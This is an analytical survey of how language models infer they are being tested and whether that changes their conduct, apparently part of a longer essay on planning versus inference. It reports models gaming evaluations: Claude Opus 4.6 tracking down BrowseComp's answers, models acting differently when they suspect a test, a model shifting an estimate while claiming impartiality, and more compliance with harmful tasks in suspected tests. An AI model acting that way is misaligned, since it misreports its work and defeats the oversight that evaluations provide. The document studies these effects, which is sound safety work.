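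The results for verbs are harder to reconcile with a fixed target. When the researchers forced the wrong verb on small Qwen-3 models, the models almost always gave the right number anyway, as in "there are 1 dog". The 14- and 32-billion-parameter models were much more likely to change the number to match the verb, so after "is" they tended to write "1" even if more dogs were left. These larger models are better planners by the two conditions, yet they kept the correct number less often. A predictor would behave this way if it treated the verb as strong evidence about the number, and a planner might too if it gave grammar more weight than arithmetic. By contrast, when Maar and colleagues wrote "is" for Gemma3-27B, it never answered "1".

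### Tests that could separate the readings

Researchers could change the evidence but not the target by varying what the text shows about the author's habits. Suppose a text contains several phrases like "a apple" and "a office", and then needs to name the person who handles financial records. The noun should still be "accountant". A model that predicts the article from the author's habits should write "a accountant", while a model that chooses the article to make the phrase correct should write "an". Researchers could also check whether the features for "accountant" stay equally active while their effect on the article changes. Pretrained models would be best for this test, because an instruction-tuned model may have learned to correct errors regardless of the author's habits.

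The reverse test would change what a word leads to without changing what the author would write. Imagine a transcript of someone typing the same sentence, with an earlier mention that a program will replace the next noun with "bookkeeper". The typist doesn't know this. A model that predicts what the typist will write should produce "an", while one that chooses the article to make the finished sentence correct should produce "a". Like the toll on the route to the station, the replacement changes the best plan but not the explanation. A model might process such an unusual setup incorrectly, so researchers would first have to check that it has picked up the information about the replacement that the typist lacks.

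Researchers could also change the target with reinforcement learning, by using the same first lines as before and rewarding a model only when its line ends in "green". The reward would contain no information about any author, so if the model began to prepare for "green" from the start of the line, it would have learned to choose early words for what they lead to. If this took very little training and relied on the features that already prepared for rhymes, the original mechanism would look more like planning with a replaceable target. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this kind of training puts more pressure on models to plan, because a model that continues from its own outputs has to deal with its own mistakes.

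A further test would ask the model for a deliberately wrong answer about the keys, to separate what it believes from what it is about to say. The model might know that three are left but intend to write "1". If it writes "is", the verb depends on the number it will state rather than the number it believes is correct. This would count against the simplest version of the inference reading, in which the fact about the keys causes both the verb and the number. A more flexible version would still fit this result, because the common cause could be what an author who is giving a wrong answer intends to say.

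### When there may be nothing to separate

The inference reading is most natural when the later word depends on a fact that is true regardless of what the model writes. For example, three keys are left even if the sentence stops after "Now there", and people who handle financial records are called accountants whether or not anyone finishes the definition. The model can be right or wrong about such facts, and researchers can check whether the same representation also affects its answers to other questions about them.

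The rabbit example is different because nobody has chosen the ending when the model starts the second line. During training, a poet had already chosen the last word of each line, so a model could infer it from the words so far. When the model writes the line, "rabbit" and "habit" both rhyme with "grab it", and nothing outside the model makes one of them the right answer. If the model represents "rabbit" as the likely ending and this leads it to write "like a starving", the inference helps to make itself true, as it did for White's quick mate in the chess game.

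The active features for "rabbit" and "habit" could be described as estimates of how a poet would end the line or as options that the model is choosing between. These descriptions are hard to distinguish because a good model of a poet who picks the rhyme first will also pick a rhyme first, write towards it, and switch to another if something rules it out. They lead to different predictions only where a typical poet's behaviour differs from the best way to reach the rhyme, as in the tests above. A model might behave like a predictor in some of those cases and like a planner in others. Or it might never have learned anything that settles what it would do, in which case there may be no fact about whether it planned "rabbit" or predicted it.

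## How does a model work out that it is being tested?

Whether an input was produced for a test is already settled when a model receives it, unlike the last word of a line a poet has yet to write, which may not have been chosen yet. "This is a test" is therefore a hypothesis about a hidden cause, and the model can be right or wrong about it. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that its input comes from a test. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it or behaving any differently.

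### What "this is a test" can mean

The phrase "being tested" covers at least three hypotheses. The input may come from a test-like source, such as a published set of exam questions. Someone may be evaluating this particular model. Or the whole environment may be a simulation, with invented emails, files and colleagues.

Each of these can be true without the others. A student who pastes in an old exam question isn't evaluating the model. A developer can evaluate a model on real material. For example, *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes a method called LURE, which replays records of real use and adds a test prompt at the end. And a user who asks a model to play a character in an imaginary company has created a simulation, perhaps only for fun.

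Whether a model says a transcript comes from a test can depend on what exactly it is asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed language models transcripts of conversations and coding sessions and asked, in several wordings, whether they came from tests or from real use. For transcripts from SWE-bench, a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) made from real software faults, GPT-5.4 always answered that they came from a benchmark. But when asked whether the motivation was to get a practical task done or to measure the model's performance, it never chose measurement for the same transcripts. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the test answer at least 90% of the time on every benchmark, whatever the wording.

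A model that notices something artificial about a scenario still has to infer the scenario's purpose. Google DeepMind's interpretability team read Gemini's reasoning in contrived scenarios, such as one where an AI could use blackmail to avoid deletion. Gemini sometimes interpreted the scenario as a trap or a safety evaluation, and sometimes as a puzzle or role-play, and its behaviour varied with its interpretation.

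### Adding up the odds

Suppose that one in ten of a model's inputs comes from a test, so the odds of a test are 1:9. The present input is a multiple-choice question, which is four times as likely in a test as in ordinary use. It mentions a city called "Exampleville", which is three times as likely in a test. But the user also makes a typing mistake and corrects it in the next message, which is only half as likely in a test. These three numbers are likelihood ratios, and Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by each of them:

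1/9 × 4 × 3 × 0.5 = 6/9

Odds of 6:9 are a probability of 0.40. The probability rises from 0.10 to 0.31 after the multiple-choice format and to 0.57 after the city's name, then falls to 0.40 after the correction. In logarithms, the calculation is a sum:

−2.20 + 1.39 + 1.10 − 0.69 = −0.41 (rounded)

A learned mapping can do this with one weight per cue, without comparing complete explanations of the input.

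The sum is correct only if the cues are independent once we know whether the input is a test. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) makes this assumption for the ideal player of a game, who samples four options to find the biased one. The observations are independent under the rules of the game, but the cues in a prompt may not be.

For example, people who write multiple-choice questions may tend to invent names, whether or not they are testing a model. Suppose that 60% of multiple-choice questions contain an invented name, both in tests and in ordinary use. Once the model has counted the format, the name adds no evidence, so its likelihood ratio should be 1 instead of 3. The odds are then 2:9 and the probability is 0.18, less than half of what the simple sum gives. The correct ratio for the name takes the format into account:

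P(name | format, test) / P(name | format, ordinary use)

Training could shrink the weights of cues that usually occur together, but a fixed weight would then be too small when one of them occurs alone.

The prior matters as much as the cues. If half of the inputs came from tests, the original three cues would give a 0.86 probability of a test. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models estimated a 15% to 55% probability that they were being evaluated, even when they were told in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) that they were deployed. With no system prompt, the probability was about the same or higher. One possible reason is that test designers also tell models that they are deployed. If that statement is equally common in tests and in real use, it should not change the odds.

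A model with a badly wrong prior can also misread good evidence. A forum post, *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, reports that Gemini 3 Pro often mistook real use for a test and assumed everything around it was fabricated. Storyboard18 describes how the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried to convince Gemini 3 that it was November 2025. The model's training data ended in 2024, and it insisted he was trying to trick it. Suppose it gave a prior probability of 0.001 to the date being real and 0.01 to a user faking it. If the evidence is equally likely in both cases, a model that correctly applies Bayes' rule will still consider a fake ten times as likely.

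### How well models tell tests from real use

Needham, Edkins and colleagues made the first systematic measurement in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). As Li and colleagues describe it, the study asked nine leading models to classify 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. It scored them by AUROC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen test transcript a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The best model reached 0.83 overall, and the best result for agentic transcripts, in which a model uses tools over many steps, was 0.95. People did better overall, at about 0.92, according to Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*

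AUROC depends only on how a model ranks the transcripts, so it doesn't measure the model's prior probability of being tested. A model that gave every test a 0.95 probability of being a test and every real conversation 0.90 would have a perfect AUROC, even though it would mistake real conversations for tests.

Li and colleagues tested 12 models on newer material and found AUROCs ranging from 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than the older ones. These scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier study's, because the transcripts differed and Li and colleagues chose the most effective questions for each model.

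Li and colleagues also found that the style of Claude's replies outweighed the evidence in users' requests, although style reveals little about why anyone made those requests. Every model rated coding sessions with Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. But when the researchers kept only the user's first message and had the classifying model write its own reply, the tasks from those same sessions looked the most like tests.

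*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) separates two other kinds of evidence, the task and the environment. The researchers summarised tasks from records of UK AI Security Institute staff using a coding assistant, then had a language model simulate the user and the tools while the model under test did the same tasks. Four models were each given a real record and a simulated one and had to say which came from a test. Most did worse than chance, and the best was right only 62% of the time. But the models rated simulated tasks that offered a chance to sabotage safety research as more test-like than the real records.

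A task can therefore look suspicious even when the simulation is good enough to hide that the environment is artificial. Souly and colleagues point out that this may be unavoidable, since models are probably not yet used for many of the high-stakes tasks that safety tests cover. They add that models would probably also suspect a test if they were given the same tasks in real use.

### The reasons models give

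Needham and colleagues also sorted the reasons models gave for suspecting a test into four categories. Some models cited the formatting of the task, such as multiple-choice options, and some cited artificial inputs, such as made-up websites. Others remembered a known benchmark or reasoned about the purpose of the input. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (Singh and Chaudhary, 2026) used the same categories to compare six smaller models. The table shows the percentage of responses in which each category was the main reason.

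| Model | Artificial inputs | Formatting | Remembered benchmark | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 52.5 | 43.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 51.5 | 38.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 58.5 | 35.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 39.0 | 30.5 | 5.5 | 10.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 32.5 | 33.5 | 15.0 | 17.5 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 32.0 | 28.0 | 17.5 | 19.5 |

Formatting and artificial inputs make up 90% or more of the reasons given by models with fewer than 5 billion parameters. For the two largest models, with around 12 billion parameters, they make up a little over 60%, while purpose and remembered benchmarks together make up about 35%.

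These figures describe what models write when asked. Singh and Chaudhary told the models to decide whether each text came from a test and to point out specific evidence, so the models might not have looked for that evidence on their own. Another language model, Llama-3.3-70B, assigned each response to a single category, and its labels matched those of human annotators 93% of the time. A larger model may also just be better at writing about purpose, even if formatting still determines its answer.

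Singh and Chaudhary estimated how much each token in a prompt contributed to the model's answer. In Phi-3 Mini, the most influential 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of the total contribution, compared with about 45% in Phi-3 Medium. They conclude that larger models take in more of the context. This may be right, but a model that adds up many small cues would show the same pattern. When prompts were rewritten to look like real work, 39% to 60% of "test" answers changed to "real use", depending on the model. The effect was largest in two of the smallest models, but surface cues clearly affected the larger models' answers too.

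### Recognising a format or weighing explanations

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes could separate test prompts from real ones in all six open models it examined. Devbunova shows why such results are hard to interpret. She trained a probe on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B in the usual way, using benchmark questions as tests and chatbot conversations as real use. She then had real requests rewritten in a benchmark format, and the probe labelled 94.5% of them as tests. A second probe, trained on data in which format and purpose varied separately, labelled 7.2% of them as tests. This probe may have learned something about purpose, but all the real requests came from one collection, so it may also have learned to recognise that collection.

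*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used Devbunova's prompts to measure how well models can tell, when asked, whether they are being tested. The best AUROC among 37 open models was 0.714 on chat transcripts from Needham and colleagues' study, but 0.622 on Devbunova's prompts. The instruction-tuned 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 fell from 0.676 to 0.508, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

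Format is reasonable evidence of a test, since few people ask a chatbot for help by writing out four labelled options. Even an ideal Bayesian would mistake a real request rewritten this way for a test. Devbunova's informal test prompts are also opening lines of everyday dialogues, which contain little sign of a test. The low scores therefore partly reflect how hard the prompts are to classify. Still, a model that drops to chance when format stops being informative probably relied on little else.

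Nayan and colleagues also compared Qwen3 models with and without written reasoning before the answer. The reasoning changed AUROC by less than 0.015 in every case. If these models had to search over explanations to detect a test, reasoning first should have helped. Together with the results on format, this suggests that the smaller open models mostly recognise familiar patterns.

Leading models show some signs of weighing explanations. In an example from Li and colleagues, a spreadsheet task ends with the notice "We will also grade your final message." Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated the notice as decisive evidence of a test. GPT-5.4 answered that real work is also reviewed, and classified the task as practical. It was wrong, but it had considered a second explanation for the notice, which it wouldn't have needed to do if it simply associated grading with tests. That comparison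 may not have determined its answer, though, because GPT-5.4 could have recognised a business task first and explained the notice away afterwards.

Researchers could check this by giving a cue an innocent explanation. Suppose the user with the multiple-choice question adds that they are studying for a driving exam. The format is then about as likely in ordinary use as in a test, so its likelihood ratio should fall from 4 to about 1, and on that evidence alone the probability of a test should return from 0.31 to 0.10. A model that only associates the format with tests would stay near 0.31. A model that has learned a more elaborate mapping could still pass, so the experiment would have to use unfamiliar combinations of cues and explanations.

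### A search for the source of a question

The clearest case of search comes from BrowseComp, a web-research test. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had identified the benchmark while taking it, in two of 1,266 problems. According to The Decoder's article *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test*, the model first searched for the answer in the ordinary way. In one case, this search used about 30 million tokens and covered 12 languages.

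After hundreds of failed searches, the model began to examine the question itself, which was so specific that it seemed contrived. The model considered that the question might come from GAIA, a benchmark for AI agents, or might have no answer and be a test of whether an AI would admit this. It then went through known benchmarks one by one, ruled out GAIA after checking 122 of its questions, and eventually identified BrowseComp and obtained the answers.

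The model carried out a full abductive search. It came up with possible sources for the question, worked out what would be true if each were correct (the question would appear in that benchmark), checked, and used the result to decide what to try next. Models did badly at this kind of follow-up in Elenchos, where they had to diagnose changes in a formal system. It was easier here because an exact match between two questions leaves little doubt about the source.

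This case is also less open to the objection that written reasoning only justifies an answer the model already had. The model had to retrieve the benchmarks' questions to compare them with its own, and Anthropic says the model didn't know beforehand which benchmark it was taking. The objection could still apply to the model's initial suspicion that it was being tested, which may have come simply from recognising that the question was worded like a test question, as smaller models recognise a format. The model then found the particular test by searching.

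The behaviour was rare, but the model tried the same strategy on 16 other problems and failed for technical reasons. In all of these searches, the model wrote out long reasoning and had access to the web, so they are not evidence that a model can compare explanations in this way within one forward pass.

The model stopped explaining once it had identified BrowseComp. Obtaining the answers was planning, because the model did it to get an answer it could submit. In one of the two cases it first checked the answer with an ordinary web search, and in the other it submitted the answer directly.

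But planning had also begun earlier. After its old approach to the question failed, the model began looking for the question's source as another way to answer it. In four of the problems, the search for the benchmark completely replaced the original search, and the model never gave a usable answer. Although the model was looking for the source in order to answer the question, it still relied on the evidence to decide which source was right. It ruled out GAIA because the question wasn't among those it had checked there, even though finding it in GAIA would have served its aim just as well.

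## Does the inference of being tested show in what a model says and does?

When Claude Opus 4.6 tracked down BrowseComp, it wrote out its suspicion and then acted on it, so both steps were visible in its reasoning. But these steps don't always occur together, so *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes recognising a test, saying so and acting on it.

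### Asking, counting and reading

Researchers can ask a model whether an interaction is a test, count how often it mentions a test unprompted, or look in its activations for signs that it recognizes one. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) does the first two with simulations of a coding agent inside an AI company. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models raise the possibility of a test much less often in these simulations than in Petri, the open-source framework AISI built them on. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 gives AISI's results for three models.

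| Measure | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions a test unprompted | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Recognises a single test when asked | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Picks the test out of two conversations | 62% | 72% | 80% |

Opus 4.6 mentions being tested much less often than Opus 4.5, but the other two rows suggest that it recognises tests better. The jump from 12.5% to 45.5% probably exaggerates the improvement, because a model can recognise more tests just by calling more conversations tests, including real ones. This doesn't help when it has to choose between two conversations, and there the gain was only eight percentage points. In the standard statistical model of such choices, a gain of this size would raise recognition of single tests from 12.5% to about 22%, if the model mistook real conversations for tests no more often than before. The rest of the increase would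 come from the model answering "test" more readily.

The drop in mentions is also hard to interpret. Anthropic concludes that Opus 4.6 is good at recognising tests but doesn't consistently mention when it recognises one. Alternatively, the model may consider whether it is being tested only when someone asks. The rate of mentions also depends on the test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, saw so many mentions in early versions of Opus 4.6 that it declined to give a formal assessment.

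A model's written reasoning can also misdescribe what influenced its answer. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user added that a donation would go to a good cause if the estimate was below 40 million and to a bad cause if it was above. In a summary of its reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly promised an honest estimate regardless of the bet, while lowering its figure from 54 million to 36 million. If a model can be influenced by a bet while denying it, then its failure to mention a test is weak evidence that the test had no influence.

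To check whether the model recognized tests without saying so, Anthropic used an activation oracle, a copy of the model trained to describe activations in words. The researchers applied it to 50 random tokens from each transcript of a scenario where the model could resort to blackmail. They counted the model as aware if any of the 50 descriptions mentioned a test, and found very high rates of awareness, even in transcripts that never mentioned one. But this rule can easily overcount, because if the oracle wrongly mentioned a test for 2% of tokens, the model would be counted as aware in 64% of transcripts by chance.

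*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* measured the correlation between a probe's score on a model's activations and how clearly the model mentioned a test, across 1,000 prompts from an honesty benchmark. The correlation never exceeded 0.19 in any of the six models, and in four of them, random directions in the activations did at least as well as the probe. However, the probe had little variation to predict, since at least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no sign of awareness and every prompt came from a test.

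### A model trained to mark tests

To check any of these methods properly, we need to know which prompts a model recognised as tests. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) tried to provide this information in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. A model organism is a model that researchers train to have a property they want to study. This one was trained to recognise tests and signal this with a marker, without discussing it.

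The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents about a fictional company whose "X100" models add a section sign (§) to their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Qwen began to do the same, but it also reasoned at length about whether it was in a test. The researchers then had another language model remove such passages from Qwen's reasoning, and trained Qwen to prefer the edited versions. Afterwards it rarely mentioned tests, except on exam-style questions. In up to 20% of its responses to those, it still noted that the prompt looked like a test question.

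The table shows how often the model used the sign under each system prompt. MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions, BBH contains reasoning puzzles, and HarmBench contains harmful requests. EvalAwareBench was built to study evaluation awareness, and WildChat contains real conversations with ChatGPT.

| Prompts | No system prompt | Told it is an X100 model | Also told it is being evaluated | Also told it is not |
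|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 90.8% | 99.7% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| BBH | 60.6% | 63.2% | 83.3% | 0.9% |
| HarmBench | 0.0% | 5.0% | 94.3% | 0.0% |
| EvalAwareBench | 2.6% | 11.7% | 70.8% | 0.3% |
| WildChat | 7.7% | 14.8% | 62.1% | 0.2% |

In the last two columns, the same prompts produce very different rates, so the sign doesn't depend on format alone. But the system prompts there state whether the model is being tested, so the difference shows that it learned the rule, not that it can infer when it is in a test. When the system prompt doesn't state this, the model mostly uses the sign on exam-style questions. Without a system prompt, it never used the sign on HarmBench, although 14% of the original Qwen model's responses there expressed suspicion that the user was evaluating it.

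Across 3,176 prompts, the sign tended to appear where the original model had remarked that a prompt looked like a test question (rank correlation 0.42). Its correlation with remarks that someone might be evaluating the model was slightly negative (−0.09). The sign therefore seems to stand for "this is an exam question" more than "somebody is testing me". The choice of training examples may have contributed to this, because the researchers kept only the benchmark prompts where the model had used the sign and the WildChat prompts where it hadn't, and the two kinds of prompt also differ in format.

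Donnelly and colleagues then tested whether existing methods could predict the sign from activations before it appeared. They fitted every method to the original model, so none could learn what the sign meant. They tried ten probes and 22 versions of the Jacobian Lens, which replaces the later layers with their average effect to estimate which words an activation tends to promote. They also asked an activation oracle whether the model believed it was in a test or in real use. The table gives the AUROC of the best version of each method, measured just before the model began to reason. The Triggers prompts are harmful requests that name either plausible or obviously fake websites.

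| Method | WildChat | BBH | EvalAwareBench | Triggers | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.794 | 0.850 | 0.512 | 0.527 | 0.661 |
| Jacobian Lens | 0.821 | 0.777 | 0.657 | 0.516 | 0.717 |
| Activation oracle | 0.562 | 0.716 | 0.702 | 0.517 | 0.632 |

No method worked on all four sets, and on Triggers all three scored close to chance. The BBH scores mean little, because the first word of a prompt, "Answer" or "Make", predicts the sign with an AUROC of 0.973. The scores are also somewhat inflated, because they are for the best of many versions. Still, some of the failures may be due to the label, since a probe that correctly detected suspicion about the user's motives would score badly against a sign that mostly marks exam questions.

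One direction in the activations came from pairs of prompts in which the model is talking to either a real user or an evaluator. Its median AUROC was only 0.485, but steering towards the evaluator raised the rate of signs on HarmBench from 5.0% to 40.8%, and steering away lowered it to 0.2%. Similarly, in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, steering with a direction that barely predicted mentions of a test could make some models mention one much more often. Steering may work like telling the model that it is being tested. If so, these results show what the model would do with this information, but not whether it already had it.

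### When recognition changes conduct

A simple formula shows what else matters besides recognition. Let p be the probability the model gives to being tested. Let a be how often it would carry out a harmful request if it were certain of a test, and b how often if it were certain of real use. If it weights the two by their probabilities, the overall rate is:

p × a + (1 − p) × b

In the earlier Exampleville example, the cues raised p from 0.10 to 0.40. Suppose b is 25%. If the model behaves better in tests and a is 5%, the cues lower the rate from 23% to 17%. If it treats tests as make-believe and a is 45%, they raise the rate from 27% to 33%. If a equals b, even complete certainty makes no difference. Li and colleagues point out that both kinds of change are plausible, since a model may behave well because someone is testing it, or badly because its actions in a simulation have no consequences.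 Real models may not average the two rates this smoothly, and might change their behaviour only when nearly certain that they are being tested.

Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, found changes in both directions. They trained probes on passages where three open models did or didn't reason about being tested, then edited the models' weights to make such reasoning more or less common. They gave the models 150 harmful tasks, such as forging an academic transcript, in two versions, one naming a real institution, such as Stanford University, and one naming an invented institution, such as "Test University". The table shows how often the models carried out the task, with the rate for real names first.

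| Model | Unmodified | Less aware | More aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 36.2% / 69.7% | 28.8% / 53.0% | 56.3% / 85.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 20.1% / 37.5% | 41.8% / 68.0% | 22.2% / 42.2% |
| Distill-Qwen-32B | 12.0% / 20.8% | 9.3% / 15.4% | 27.5% / 40.2% |

All three unmodified models complied more often when the institution was invented. Making QwQ and Distill-Qwen more aware of being tested made them more compliant, which fits the idea that they treat a test as make-believe. Making Qwen3 less aware roughly doubled its compliance, as if suspicion had been making it refuse. But making Qwen3 more aware also raised its compliance slightly, which the formula can't explain with fixed values of a and b. The edits may have weakened its refusals in some other way. They also changed how often the models called a scenario hypothetical, so we can't tell whether the effect came from believing that someone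 was watching or from believing that nothing was real. Abdelnabi and Salem found no significant change on two other sets of harmful requests, where another language model judged compliance.

Anthropic tried to suppress evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 by subtracting four different directions from its activations, with unrelated directions as controls. In simulated conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour, subtracting a direction that contrasted a test with an ordinary conversation moderately increased misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts. The other directions had much smaller effects. In scenarios that gave the model a chance to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, misbehaviour stayed near zero in every condition, even when the model mentioned a test much less often.

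The low rate of blackmail doesn't show how the model would behave if it were truly unaware, because awareness remained fairly common by the oracle's generous measure even after Anthropic suppressed it. The increase in cooperation with misuse could mean that the model behaves better in tests than in real use. But Anthropic suggests that wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would also wonder this about real requests.

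Donnelly and colleagues summarise two other studies, in which researchers edited models' written reasoning. Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models took covert actions. Knecht and colleagues (2026) made similar edits in open reasoning models and found at most small effects on their answers. The two results are compatible, because covert actions and ordinary answers may depend on suspicion to different degrees. Removing a sentence about being tested also may not remove the inference, since the model can recognise the test again from the prompt. And the average effect could be small because larger effects cancel out, if suspicion makes a model more careful with some requests and less careful with others.

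Edits like these can show whether a model's behaviour depends on believing it is being tested, but not how often it forms that belief on its own. *Decomposing and Measuring Evaluation Awareness* (Changling Li and colleagues, 2026) measures the two separately. Donnelly and colleagues describe that study as separating how recognisable a test is from a model's tendency to act on recognising it. These roughly correspond to p and to the difference between a and b in the formula.

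In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Mowshowitz concludes from Google's safety report on the model of the same name that its evaluation awareness is much higher than before, but finds mixed evidence on how much this affects the results.

### A limit on the difference

In *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) derives an upper bound on how much a model's behaviour can differ between testing and real use. The bound depends on how much the internal state behind the model's decisions reveals about whether it is being tested.

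We can get a simple bound of this kind from standard inequalities. Suppose that half of the inputs are tests, that each response has a harm score from 0 to 1, and that being in a test affects the score only through an internal state Z. Let I be the mutual information between Z and the kind of input, which measures how much knowing Z reduces uncertainty about whether the input is a test. Then:

|average harm in tests − average harm in real use| ≤ √(2I)

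If I is 0.005, measured with natural logarithms, average harm can differ by at most 0.1 between tests and real use. If Z reveals exactly which inputs are tests, I is ln 2, or about 0.69, and the bound exceeds 1, so it no longer limits the difference. Even then, the model could behave identically in both settings, because to treat them differently it needs a reason as well as the ability to tell them apart.

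Santos-Grueiro also trained models to make the two situations harder to distinguish from their activations. He used artificial examples of bad behaviour, such as models that wrote insecure code only when a certain cue was present. The training reduced the bad behaviour without measurably harming performance on the intended tasks. In the insecure code case, the behaviour disappeared, but probes could still detect the cue. Santos-Grueiro suggests that the model stored the cue in several places. The training may also have stopped the model from acting on the cue without removing its ability to recognise it.

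### Where the link comes from

In the model that Donnelly and colleagues trained, the link between recognising a test and behaving differently came from invented training documents. Before training, Qwen described 34.5% of the MMLU prompts as looking like test questions, but it almost never used the section sign. The documents contained a rule connecting test questions with the sign, and the model began to follow it after learning to predict the documents, before any training that rewarded it for using the sign correctly. A model's behaviour can therefore come to depend on recognising a test without any planning, if the model has learned what systems like it do in tests.

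A model might learn safer behaviour in the same way, from published descriptions of how developers evaluate AI systems. Donnelly and colleagues report that Deckenbach and colleagues (2026) found some support for this. Models that had learned about evaluations in training could score as safer even when they never mentioned being tested.

A model's preferences about consequences can also link its inference of being tested to its behavior. Mowshowitz quotes a line in which Gemini 4 Argon rejects a "compiler hijack" because it would become "a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". The model had inferred that researchers might be watching, but this inference counted against the hijack only because of the model's preference for avoiding that kind of fame. A model with the opposite preference could have made the same inference and gone ahead.

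## Which of the dangers of planning carry over to inference about the past?

A model that infers it is being tested may behave better or worse as a result, depending on what it prefers to happen. The usual argument that planning is dangerous is also about a system's preferences. Comparing explanations of past events doesn't seem to require any preference about the future, so a system that only does this might avoid the danger.

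### The argument from learned optimization

Hubinger and colleagues gave the best-known version of the argument. Training may produce a network that searches internally, and this search needs an objective to score its candidates. Training selects networks by their outputs and never sets the internal objective directly, so this objective may differ from the one the developers trained it on. If it does, the network will steer the world towards outcomes the developers didn't want.

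In one example, developers reward a program for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. The program may have learned to look for doors or for red things, and it would behave the same way in training either way. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, a program that looks for red things would skilfully find its way to a red object instead of a door.

Most of this argument can also apply to explanations. A network that diagnoses unfamiliar combinations of server faults might compare them internally, and its objective would be some measure of how well each combination fits the log. This measure could be wrong too. Suppose that in the training logs, every crash caused by a full disk came right after a backup. The network might learn to favor a full disk as the diagnosis whenever a backup has just run, and then misdiagnose crashes that had other causes.

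The last step is different. An engineer who believes the wrong diagnosis may needlessly replace a disk, but the network didn't select its diagnosis to bring this about. The program that looks for red things will find another route if someone blocks its path, whereas the diagnostic network will give the same wrong answer whatever the engineer does with it.

Hubinger and colleagues say their underlying worry is optimization towards a coherent but unsafe objective. They assume that a system that searches will have coherent objectives, but they are unsure whether search is necessary or sufficient for the danger. The diagnostic network suggests that search isn't sufficient, because a search can have a faulty objective that doesn't concern outcomes.

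They also describe how explanation could lead to planning. Predicting people may require a process similar to human judgement, including motives for preferring one decision to another. A system with such a process could probably reuse it to choose its own outputs. It would then have most of what a planner needs, but not an objective of its own.

### Changing the explanation or changing the evidence

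Let S(h, e) be the score of explanation h given evidence e, such as its log prior plus its log likelihood. A system that only explains keeps the evidence fixed and looks for the best explanation:

argmaxₕ S(h, e)

A system that acts in order to have high-scoring explanations solves a different problem. If e(a) is the evidence it would receive after action a, it looks for:

argmaxₐ E[maxₕ S(h, e(a))]

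This system is a planner, even though it uses the same score. It could get a high score by making the evidence easy to explain, for example by deleting the server's log. A score for explanations is therefore safe only if the system can't use it to choose actions.

One argument that explanation is safe is that the first formula doesn't rank outcomes. Another is that evidence can correct a wrong explanation. If the engineer tests the memory and finds nothing wrong, a system that updates correctly will stop treating the memory as the likely cause. Evidence doesn't correct a goal in the same way. The program that looks for red things could learn that its developers wanted it to find doors and still use its knowledge of the maze to reach red things. Greater ability makes a good explainer more accurate, but it can make a planner with the wrong goal more dangerous.

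Evidence can correct an explanation only if a rival explanation predicts something different and the system responds to the evidence. In the cyberattack task described earlier, models usually kept their first answer through several rounds of new evidence. This is a weakness in their reasoning and doesn't indicate that they preferred some outcome.

### A system built only to explain

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed building a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without acting in it. They suggested giving it a training objective that doesn't depend on interacting with the real world. One of its uses would be to help researchers build more capable AI systems safely.

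LawZero, a nonprofit where Bengio leads the research, has since developed the proposal further. The central component of the latest version, presented in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), is the Predictor, which receives a statement and returns the probability that it is true.

The Predictor would learn from data that separates facts from claims. For example, the data would record that the Flat Earth Society's FAQ said in 2025 that the Earth is accelerating upward, without recording the claim itself as fact. Whether the claim is true is a hidden cause that the Predictor has to infer. The same applies to goals. An ordinary language model trained on an author's plea not to be shut down learns to continue it in the author's voice, while the Predictor would only have to explain why somebody wrote it.

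For harder questions, a component called the Explainer generates statements, such as a proof sketch, that might explain the evidence or support a conclusion. The Predictor estimates how likely each statement is to be true, and the system averages over several of them. The design therefore explicitly searches over explanations.

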